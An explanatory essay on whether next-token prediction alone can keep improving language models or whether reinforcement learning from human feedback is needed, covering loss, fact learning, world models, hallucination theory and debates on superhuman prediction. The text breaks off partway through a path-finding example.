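# Whether Text Prediction Alone Can Keep Improving Language Models, or Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Is Needed

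## The argument and the two kinds of training it compares

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, and their developers train them in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. During post-training, which includes all later training, developers adjust the model to answer questions, follow instructions and finish tasks. The best-known form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

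Researchers disagree about how far text prediction alone can improve language models. One argument is that prediction will stop producing gains, further progress will have to come from human feedback, and progress will then slow because human feedback is hard to get. Judging this argument requires knowing something about what each kind of training does.

### Predicting the next token

Software first splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model then uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, the software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the usual amount of pretraining text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. A trillion tokens take up roughly 3 to 5 terabytes, and laboratories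 gather and filter ten to twenty times as much text as they train on.

Text prediction doesn't require people to label the training text by hand, because the text already contains what comes next. *How did large language models get that way*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with the "painfully expensive" alternative of paying people to check or write examples.

Training also needs a number for how well the model predicted. That number is the loss, or log-perplexity. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, flip the sign, and average over all the tokens:

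loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of predicted tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigned to one of them, given the tokens before it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the sum with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and the model assigned the following probabilities, which are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

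| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The last column adds up to 6.908, and the loss is a third of that, 2.303. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 10 here. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A better model might give "chocolate" a probability of 0.04, which would lower the loss to 2.07 and the perplexity to about 7.9. No model could reach a loss of zero on ordinary writing, because a sentence about what someone really likes does not always continue with "chocolate".

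The formula gives every token the same weight, whether it carries a fact or a turn of phrase, so doubling the probability of "really" would have lowered the loss by exactly as much as doubling that of "chocolate". *Process vs. Product*, an essay from the GPT-4 period on why human-level AI was not yet close, bases an objection on this. Suppose the training text reads "The capital of France is Paris." A model might wrongly guess "capital city" for "capital", or "Rome" for "Paris". Each guess changes the sentence by one word, so the essay treats them as equally bad in training and concludes that a model spends at least as much effort on matching style as on getting facts right.

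That claim is probably too strong. A model that has learned the fact can bring its loss on "Paris" close to zero, but no amount of training will let it predict with certainty whether the next writer will use "capital" or "capital city". Gains from predicting wording run out at some point, after which facts make up a larger share of what remains to be learned.

### From a base model to an assistant

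A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues text whether or not the user wants an answer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example that the base version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, may respond to a question about the capital of France with "(2 points)", because the question looks like part of an exam. Lambert gives a milder example from a much larger base model, Llama 3.1 405B. When prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it correctly supplies George W. Bush but then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a related model that has been post-trained, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

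The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers. Developers collect prompts with good answers written by people or stronger models, and continue training on those. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on better-chosen text. This takes far less data than pretraining because the base model has already learned the language and most of the facts. According to CSET's explainer, however, a model that imitates people picks up their errors and does not surpass them.

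In RLHF, people judge answers instead of writing them. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer describes the Apollo program "culminating" in a lunar landing, the other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who came home safely, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which Lambert lists as the first use of RLHF on language models, focused on tasks where asking people is the only way to tell whether a result is good.

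For some tasks, a program can check the model's output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the program checks whether the model's final answer to a math problem matches the known one, or runs tests on code the model wrote. No one has to read the output or train a reward model. The Tülu 3 project named the method in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made it popular in 2025.

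The balance between these stages has shifted considerably since 2022, when OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe of imitation followed by RLHF. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning as the centrepiece of recipes from 2025 on. In a chart included in the same talk, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing at more than half by the end of 2026.

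### Four premises

The argument compares pretraining with RLHF and leaves out RLVR. Its central term is conditional fluency, which means producing text that fits what came before it. This can require knowledge of facts as well as grammar.

1. Models acquire knowledge because it improves their conditional fluency.
2. The gains available in that way may be exhausted.
3. Further gains need a signal about what is good, and not only about what is likely. Human feedback is that signal.
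4. Human feedback is costly and limited, so progress by that route is slow or bounded.

Other publications, including *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance*, *Process vs. Product* and CSET's explainer, make similar arguments, but none makes the whole argument in this form.

The claim about fluency is the easiest to accept. Lecture slides from Stanford (2024) include the unfinished sentence "Stanford University is located in". Grammar shows that a place should come next, but predicting which place requires knowledge of the world. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes an early model that predicted reviews one character at a time and learned to tell angry reviews from happy ones because this helped it guess the next character. *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance* argues that the same mechanism also limits models, which learn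 a skill such as mathematical reasoning only as far as it helps prediction, and learn easy things before hard ones.

"Exhausted" could mean that the supply of text runs out, or that the remaining text contains too little that teaches anything difficult. The Skeptic in *Will scaling work?*, a debate between two invented characters, has the first problem in mind and expects good language data to run short within a year. On the second, *Process vs. Product* repeats a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once in every twenty or thirty words. More text would solve the first problem but would help much less with the second. The premise is also only that the gains "may" be exhausted, so the argument can show no more than a possible slowdown.

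Likely text is not always good text. GPT-3's base version sometimes claimed that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis, a common but false belief. In *What pretraining teaches*, Raschka says the pretraining objective does not include truthfulness, the ability to say where a claim came from, or the ability to match confidence to evidence. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, who built InstructGPT, started from the observation that making a model bigger does not in itself make it better at doing what its user intends. OpenAI's description of GPT-3, quoted in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), listed human feedback among the kinds of experience the model lacked.

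Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, credits John Schulman, then at OpenAI, with the best argument against relying on imitation alone. Developers may train a model to reproduce a correct answer that the model does not know. If the model learns anything general from this, it learns to answer confidently without knowledge. Developers cannot screen out such cases because they do not know what the model knows. Under reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and invented ones score badly in the long run.

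Commenters on Goldberg's post disputed the evidence for this argument. One pointed out that the InstructGPT model trained by imitation hallucinated less often than the RLHF versions. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model, and that the difference was small.

Even if Goldberg is right, it follows only that a model needs scores for its own answers, not that people must do the scoring. The third premise assumes that the first claim implies the second.

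Goldberg calls human feedback "very expensive and also slow", and says each judgment carries little information because the score comes at the end of a whole answer and does not show which part was at fault. Pretraining, by contrast, gives a correction at every token. *Process vs. Product* predicts that developers will have to gather human feedback separately for each task. CSET adds that annotators make mistakes, disagree, and have growing trouble judging outputs such as summaries of very long documents.

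Two facts in the same explainer weaken the premise. Comparing answers takes less work than writing them. A model trained on comparisons can also outdo the people who made them, because people can recognise better answers than they can write, just as a bad dancer can recognise a good one. If human feedback sets a limit, it is the point where people can no longer tell which answer is better, and that may be well above the level of their own answers.

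### Four questions the argument runs together

To measure whether loss keeps falling, developers train a larger model, or train on more or better text, and compute the average from the chocolate example on writing that the model has not seen. The result shows whether prediction is still improving, but not whether the improvement is useful to anyone.

Whether lower loss keeps bringing ability is therefore a separate question. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous nost (2021) granted that loss would keep falling with more computing and data, and that a model which had truly mastered every pattern in its text would have a large share of human abilities, but not that ability would arrive fast enough to matter. (Whether perfect prediction would amount to superintelligence is also disputed, and *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) doubts it.) A noticeably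 smarter model might take ten times the computing, or it might take a hundred successive tenfold increases. The abilities people care about could even depend on final reductions in loss too small to measure. The definition of loss doesn't rule this out, and only experience with actual models can. Raschka, writing five years later, finds it "fascinating" how well log-perplexity still tracks perceived real-world performance, while stressing that it measures prediction and not success at tasks.

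A model can also have abilities it does not show. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text, and if the text reads like a poor student's work, that continuation contains a poor student's mistakes. nost therefore considered prompting a base model a bad test of what it could do. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been fine-tuned for the task. Either the prompts failed to bring out most of GPT-3's ability or the extra size had added very little, and nost saw no way to tell which from prompting.

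Elicitation means making a model reliably use what its base version already had. The third question is whether this requires reinforcement learning. In Raschka's account, pretraining supplies the knowledge, and post-training, through both imitation and RLVR, gives access to it. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* disputes the need for reinforcement learning, arguing that base models know a great deal about the world and lack only "handles" for getting it out. It proposes labelling training text with its author, date and type, so that a user could ask for, say, a news article from a given year. The essay is a research proposal without experiments, but it illustrates that "pretraining is not enough" and "reinforcement learning is required" are different claims.

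The signal does not always have to come from people. In Go, the rules decide who won, and RLVR extends the idea to mathematics and code. CSET also describes AI feedback, in which a language model following written instructions compares answers in place of human annotators. Lambert reports that much of the feedback in what is still called RLHF now comes from AI. In 2023, Goldberg outlined another method, in which the model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether it means the same as one a person wrote. People still write the instructions, reference answers and tests for these methods, but they no longer judge every attempt.

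Andriy Burkov, whom Willison (2025) quotes, said in April 2025 that reinforcement learning works only on tasks where someone can assign a reward to the result. Burkov listed mathematics, logic and code, with factual questions that take several searches as a recent addition. *Process vs. Product* had already pointed out that a model can generate a million novels, but someone or something still has to judge which are good.

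## How predicting text teaches a model facts

The argument's first claim is that models acquire knowledge because it makes their text fit its context. Testing this requires separating four abilities that all look like good writing. Each sentence below stops just before the key word.

| Ability | Sentence to complete | Next word | What predicting it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical fluency | The keys to the cabinet | are | Agreement with "keys" and not with "cabinet" |
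| Conditional fluency | Ana hid the letter in the piano. A week later, looking for it, she opened the | piano | Keeping track of the story |
| Knowledge | The birthplace of the poet Dante is the city of | Florence | A fact that nothing earlier in the text supplies |
| Acting on knowledge | To see the city where Dante grew up, book a train to | Florence | The same fact, in a sentence that doesn't look like a statement of it |

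Conditional fluency, in the argument's broad sense, covers all four rows, because each missing word fits the text before it. The loss is computed the same way for all four, but a model can still predict the missing word correctly in the third row and get the fourth wrong.

### How much a fact lowers the loss

Suppose a model gives "Florence" a probability of 2%, and further training raises that to 90%. The loss on that token falls by ln(0.90/0.02), or about 3.8 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). That is a large improvement for one token, but if the fact is needed only once in ten million tokens, the average loss falls by only about 0.0000004 nats.

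By comparison, a grammatical pattern might help with one token in five, raising the probability of the right token from 50% to 60%. This reduces the loss by ln 1.2, or about 0.18 nats, each time, and so lowers the average loss by about 0.036 nats per token. The fact saves about twenty times as much per use, but the grammatical pattern saves roughly 100,000 times more over the whole text because it applies so much more often.

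A model largely learns things in order of how often they help it predict the text. Training works through the text in batches and adjusts the model a little after each one. A batch of a million tokens contains about 200,000 chances to correct the model's grammar, but nine out of ten such batches contain no chance to correct what it has learned about Dante's birthplace. Corrections for rare facts are infrequent, but each one can be strong. The push on the right token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so it is 0.98 for "Florence" at 2% and only 0.5 for the grammar at 50%.

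A fact needed once in ten million tokens isn't rare, since it comes up a million times in a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Learning a fact that comes up only 100 times in that set lowers the average loss by about 0.00000000004. A fall in loss of 0.004 late in training, easy to miss on a graph, could come from learning ten thousand facts of the first kind or a hundred million of the second. It could also come from slightly better guesses about commas. The size of the fall doesn't show which, so nost's worry about reductions too small to measure was reasonable.

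Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, derive the same order from theory. They split text into grammar, which has a fixed number of patterns, and knowledge, which keeps growing and has a long tail of rarely mentioned facts. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they bound the avoidable part of the loss after training on N sentences by

C₁/N + C₂/N^(1−α)

where the first term comes from grammar and the second from knowledge. C₁ and C₂ are constants, and α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the tail of rare facts is heavier. If α is 0.5, a hundred times more text shrinks the grammar term a hundredfold and the knowledge term only tenfold.

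They also trained models of many sizes on invented biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. As the models grew, the loss on the most frequent facts fell first and flattened out, then the loss on the next most frequent, and so on. Each size of model failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, even facts that appeared many times in its training data.

### Rare facts and the room to store them

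The same pattern appears in real text. For each of a set of trivia questions, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence (*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, 2022). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand.

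People who had the background text in front of them did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions were not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues then deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, so the link is probably causal. The method of counting relevant documents was crude, though, since only a third of the 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

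A model also needs enough capacity to store the facts it learns. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity by training models on facts about up to 20 million invented people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because the researchers generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits it takes to write them down. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and designs. With 100 repetitions, they stored 1 bit per parameter.

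If a university could plausibly have been founded in any of about 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits, or four to five parameters at two bits each, not counting the university's name. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

That holds under ideal conditions. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the drop to a factor of 2, because the model learned which text was worth storing. So how much a model learns depends on the quality of its training text as well as the amount.

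Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar dependence on size in models that people use. Li put 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity to 93 open models, and the logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. Reasoning, by contrast, now takes fewer parameters than it used to. Li cites an estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on standard benchmarks. Better methods can fit a skill into fewer parameters, but a founding year that can't be inferred from other facts still takes 9 bits to store.

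### Facts a model has stored but cannot use

In 2022 Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that models might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions. That now looks far too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished encoding a fact from knowing it, which ordinary quizzes don't do. A model "encodes" a fact if it can fill in the missing piece after reading the original passage that leads up to it. It "knows" the fact only if it also correctly answers four plain questions about it, two in the original direction and two reversed. For instance, if the passage leads up to the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis first played, a reversed question asks which famous band played its first gig there.

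GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but when they couldn't reason before answering, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. They failed most often on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited, but of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 85% of the popular ones and only 63% of the rare ones. Reversed questions were also harder, except when the model could choose from a list of answers, so it had encoded the connection but had trouble producing it unprompted.

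Letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't state directly. In the open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models had failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and failed recall caused a growing share of the remaining errors.

Larger models still have many obscure facts to learn from pretraining. Facts on Wikipedia are among the easiest to learn, because developers favour it and much of the web repeats it. Some of Li's hardest questions were about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name such a researcher's field and one real piece of their work. For better-known facts, the difficulty has moved from the third row of the table to the fourth.

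### Whether sequences alone teach a model about the world

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the model has learned only "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between words with no representation of what the words describe. Such a model is often called a "stochastic parrot". Evidence from ordinary language is hard to interpret because the training text is so vast that almost any answer might be in it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, therefore used the board game Othello.

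In Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap and flip some of the opponent's, so the legal moves depend on the whole board. Researchers trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as C5 and D6. The training data contained no boards or rules. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened on C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was 0.02%.

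They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. At the best layer the probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained model. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also changed the internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc as flipped. If the model used this board, its predictions should change to match the edited version. The predictions did change, with 0.12 errors per position when compared with the legal moves on the edited board. There would have been 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

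Later work strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the model's representation of the board is much simpler if one reads each square as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on the game and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy.

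The sceptic's best evidence is *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), in which Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravity should need only a few examples to do this. Instead, the forces it produced followed a nonsensical law, which changed with the sample of data. They also found that Othello models adapted to new tasks tended to rely on which moves were legal rather than on the full board.

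Both results make sense given that the training loss measures only how well a model predicts. The simulation left out the planets' gravitational pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and a model that had learned to continue ellipses would predict positions as well as one that had learned about forces. Likewise, two Othello boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction. Othello-playing models do represent the board, because legal moves are hard to work out without it, but they may rely on it less than a person would.

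*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the model's failure on the planets to assumptions it lacked, such as that nearby positions are similar and that the next position depends mainly on the last few. With these assumptions built in, the same kind of model learned Newton's version, and how far back it could look determined which version it learned. The sequences therefore contained the information, but prediction alone did not guarantee that the model would learn it in the most useful form.

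The evidence is similarly mixed for models trained on ordinary language. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites studies that found geographical coordinates inside language models, and others that found models losing track of a situation over several steps. "Only surface statistics" fairly describes some of what models learn but not all of it, and it is hard to tell from a model's predictions which parts it describes.

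### Why models state falsehoods fluently

A model may train on thousands of biographies without learning a particular person's birthday. It still has to assign probabilities to whatever follows "her date of birth is". The lowest expected loss comes from spreading them evenly over all 365 dates, which gives a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9 nats. Giving "unknown" most of the probability would usually increase the loss, because biographies seldom continue that way. Sampling from these probabilities produces a specific date in the normal style of a biography, but the date is almost always wrong.

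Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) turned this into a theorem. It concerns arbitrary facts, which no pattern in the data helps to infer, and models that are calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities they give to statements match how often such statements occur. For these, and leaving out terms that are tiny for large training sets,

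rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − calibration error

Facts that appear only once in a training set indicate how much the set leaves out, just as a birdwatcher who has spotted most species only once should expect plenty of new ones tomorrow. If 20% of the birthday statements in a training set appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text will be new. A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to birthday statements that were not in its training set. Nothing in the training set shows which of those are true, and each person has 364 false dates and one true one, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements, even if the training text contains no errors.

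Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the previous one, on 10,000 film records at a time, and varied how many of the records appeared just once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40%, because it made the models overconfident about things they had learned well. False statements at this rate are therefore a consequence of good calibration, and a developer who accepts worse calibration can reduce them.

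The theorem doesn't explain errors about facts that appear several times, yet models also invent details about well-documented books and articles. Limited capacity is probably part of the explanation, since Pan and colleagues found that small models make up facts that appeared many times in their training data. Rarity matters too. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on nonexistent concepts, models behaved much as they do with real but rare ones. Kalai and colleagues also blame how developers score models, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing. Training with human feedback is one way to discourage this.

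### Where "only because of fluency" claims too much

Pretraining selects only for lower loss. A base model learned what it knows because that knowledge, or something learned along with it, improved its predictions somewhere in the text. To that extent, the first premise is correct. This also explains the trouble with recall, since a model that learned a fact by predicting one kind of passage may well fail to produce it in another.

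Training rewards more than fluency. "The birthplace of the poet Dante is the city of Siena" is fluent but false, and a model that expects "Siena" will have a higher loss whenever the text gives the right city, Florence. Prediction therefore penalises fluent falsehoods, provided the truth appears often enough in the training text.

A model trained only to predict text can know some facts that its text doesn't contain. It mostly has to read arbitrary facts in the text, but it can work out systematic facts from rules. For example, it can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the two numbers together. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied cases in between, where known facts make a new statement plausible but don't settle it. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given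 properties and DNA changes with given effects, then scored them on answers that became available only after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models that had seen more facts exactly once in training made more correct discoveries.

By the theorem, those same facts should produce more falsehoods, and Uzunoglu and colleagues calculate the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods. If a fraction γ of the plausible new statements a model makes are true, it produces γ/(1−γ) discoveries for every falsehood among them, or one for one when γ is a half. Because the model gives probability to statements it hasn't seen, it produces some true statements about chemistry, where it has patterns to use, but also false birthdays, which follow no pattern.

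Predicting text may be a limited way to learn what actions do, because knowing what people write about an action is different from knowing its effects. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that predicting varied text can give a model implicit knowledge of the world, but that models get better at predicting the consequences of actions when developers train them directly on records of actions and their results. This training still works by prediction, but it uses text that few people would write unless asked.

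## Whether perfect prediction would contain every ability

The argument's second premise is that the gains from predicting text may run out. That could happen even with unlimited text and computing, if the best possible predictor still lacked abilities that people want. A common reason to expect this is that people wrote the text, so a model trained on it should be no more capable than they are. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that this doesn't follow.

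### Predicting people and imitating them

Yudkowsky's example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer picks two primes, say 101 and 113, multiplies them and puts the product, 11,413, first. A model reading from left to right sees 11,413 and has to predict 101, so it must factor the number. If the primes have 300 digits each, a laptop can still multiply them in an instant, but no published method lets ordinary computers factor the product in a reasonable time. Being able to factor would also cut the model's loss from about 680 nats to almost zero, because a model that can't factor must spread its probability over roughly 10²⁹⁷ primes.

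Ordinary writing contains milder cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and predicting it well takes more than knowing how scientists write. Predicting which mistake a writer will make may take a better understanding of the subject than the writer has. The argument runs:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting the particular text that appears, and not merely for writing something similar.
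2. Predicting what a process will produce can take more ability than carrying out the process.
3. A model trained on human text can therefore keep lowering its loss by gaining abilities that the writers lacked.

Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that a language model's task is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the task has no ceiling at the human level but rejected the comparison. Brains also devote much of their effort to predicting what the senses will report, and a brain with unlimited resources could keep getting better at it. In Kulveit's view, people and models differ in the data they predict and the limits they work under. Yudkowsky replied that the comparison was never his point and that he was arguing against the belief that a model trained to imitate people can't become smarter than they are.

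Kulveit's other objection is stronger because it challenges the second step, from "would lower the loss" to "will be learned". People have good reason to predict lottery numbers, but that doesn't mean they can. A model with limited capacity would waste it on predicting writers' random slips, and it can often predict their regular mistakes with the least capacity by reproducing the reasoning behind them. Another critic imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time takes no special ability. Similarly, predicting the list of primes perfectly would take superhuman ability, but that doesn't mean training will produce it.

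Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who wrote about the strategic effects of language models in the same period, expected gains from pretraining to weaken near the human level:

1. A base model can write a recipe or explain physics because it reproduces the kind of thing people write.
2. As it improves, its output gets closer to what people write at their best.
3. Progress on such tasks should therefore slow down around the best human performance.

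On this view, it is a mistake to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond human ability. Cotton-Barratt made an exception for abilities that belong to the training process, such as finding patterns in text, because the model isn't copying anyone when it uses them. This exception fits a study cited in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), in which language models were already better than people at predicting the next token of web text.

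Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument will reject Cotton-Barratt's first premise, at least as a general rule. Both sides may be right about different tasks. One commenter suggested testing this by comparing two ways of having a model forecast how a news story ends. The model would either predict the ending directly or predict what a person reasoning step by step about the story would write. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful human reasoning. The commenter expected each method to do better in some respects.

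In 2025 Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made a different objection, which starts from the text and not from the ability of its writers:

1. Pretraining brings a model's probabilities closer to those of text on the internet.
2. That text contains no superhuman behaviour.
3. Better prediction alone will therefore not produce superhuman behaviour.

Suppose a model had worked out how to make advanced AI reliably do what people intend, a problem known as alignment. Given the opening "The solution to alignment is:", it should still say that nobody has found one, because that is how such a page would continue. A cleverer prompt, such as the start of a textbook from 2050, doesn't help much, because pages that begin that way today are mostly fiction or discussions of prompting.

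Critics can accept the first two premises and deny that the third follows, since text can imply more than it contains. For example, a model can compare two numbers that it has never seen together. Millidge was unsure how far this goes, and pointed out that many explanations may fit the same text. A model in pretraining can't run an experiment to choose between them, as a scientist would, because it only reads text.

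People in these disputes mix up three possible limits, each with different remedies. The text may leave out the necessary information, training may fail to produce an ability that would lower the loss, or the model may have the ability but not show it.

### Information that the text leaves out

If a doctor's notes read "The blood test came back", the next word depends on the patient's blood. A perfect predictor could only base its prediction on how often the test comes back positive for patients with similar notes.

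Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, reduces the problem to a text made of 0s and 1s. The source of the digits has two settings. In one the digits strictly alternate, and in the other each digit is a fair coin toss. The predictor sees only the digits. Suppose it has just seen a run of alternating digits and, quite correctly, puts the chance of the alternating setting at 90%. Its probability that the next digit will differ from the last one is then

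0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

If the source is tossing coins, the right figure is 0.5, so the predictor's 0.95 is far too high. More training or a bigger model would not help, because 0.95 is already the best prediction that can be made from the digits.

Corielli calls this "false authority", which is a little harsh, because the next digit will differ in 95% of runs that look like this one, just as predicted. The predictor is overconfident only in the minority of cases where the coin is being tossed, and it can't distinguish those cases from the rest.

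Outside evidence can help. Corielli adds a signal, such as a retrieved document or the output of a software tool, that identifies the true setting with probability γ. If the signal points to coin tosses, the predictor should lower its 90% to

0.9(1 − γ) / [0.9(1 − γ) + 0.1γ]

A signal that is right 80% of the time lowers the probability of alternation only to 69%, so alternation is still the more likely prediction. A signal that is right 95% of the time lowers it to 32%. The signal makes the correct setting more likely than the wrong one only if its accuracy, γ, is greater than the probability the predictor assigned to the wrong setting from the text alone. Only a perfect signal removes the error entirely. The model must also have learned to treat the signal as evidence.

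This ceiling is real, but it gives little support to the claim that human feedback must come next. People comparing two versions of the doctor's notes wouldn't know the test result either, so someone would still have to look it up.

### Abilities too small to notice in the loss

An ability, such as recalling rare facts, may also lower the loss so little that training does little to produce it. Early forecasters of larger models disagreed mainly about whether this applies to the abilities people care about.

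The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the optimistic case in 2020 in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The essay describes neural networks as lazy, because they first learn whatever is easiest, such as memorised phrases and superficial patterns. A model can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition. But it can't memorise every sum on the internet, and at some point the general method takes less space. On this account, a larger model trained on more varied text has to stop relying on shortcuts and learn real abilities. GPT-3 was the main evidence. It was 117 times larger than GPT-2, its loss had fallen about as far as the trend from smaller models predicted, and it could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. The essay predicted that models with trillions of parameters would be affordable and worth building.

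In 2021 nost expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language, but would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. nost reasoned that the training loss penalises a model most where it predicts worst, so each increase in size goes into improving its weakest areas. The model would therefore become a little more reliable at everything and seldom acquire a new skill. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up in a hospital wing. nost predicted that GPT-4 would still make such errors, only less often.

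By the time the essay came out that November, nost no longer stood by all of it. BIG-Bench, a project that tests models on a large collection of tasks, had shown early results for four of them. Models improved smoothly on two, but on the other two they improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

The forecast that larger models wouldn't be smarter in any new way now looks wrong, since current systems solve problems far beyond GPT-2's abilities. But developers also trained those systems with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that Gwern was right about prediction alone.

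Both forecasts assume that whether a model learns an ability depends on how much that ability lowers the loss. But a small experiment from 2024 showed that a model can fail to ever learn an ability that would greatly lower its loss.

### A path-finding task that defeats next-token training

Critics often say that language models' errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of getting each token wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this argument assumes the model has learned to predict each token well, in which case software could check its output and back up after an error. They wanted to know whether training always teaches a model to predict that well.

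Their task is a simple maze. Several paths of equal length lead out from a starting point, and one of them ends at the goal. The model reads all the links in random order, then the start and the goal, and has to write out the route. A small example:

- Links: 25→8, 3→12, 7→3, 8→61, 7→25, 12→40
- Start: 7. Goal: 61
- Correct route: 7, 25, 8, 61

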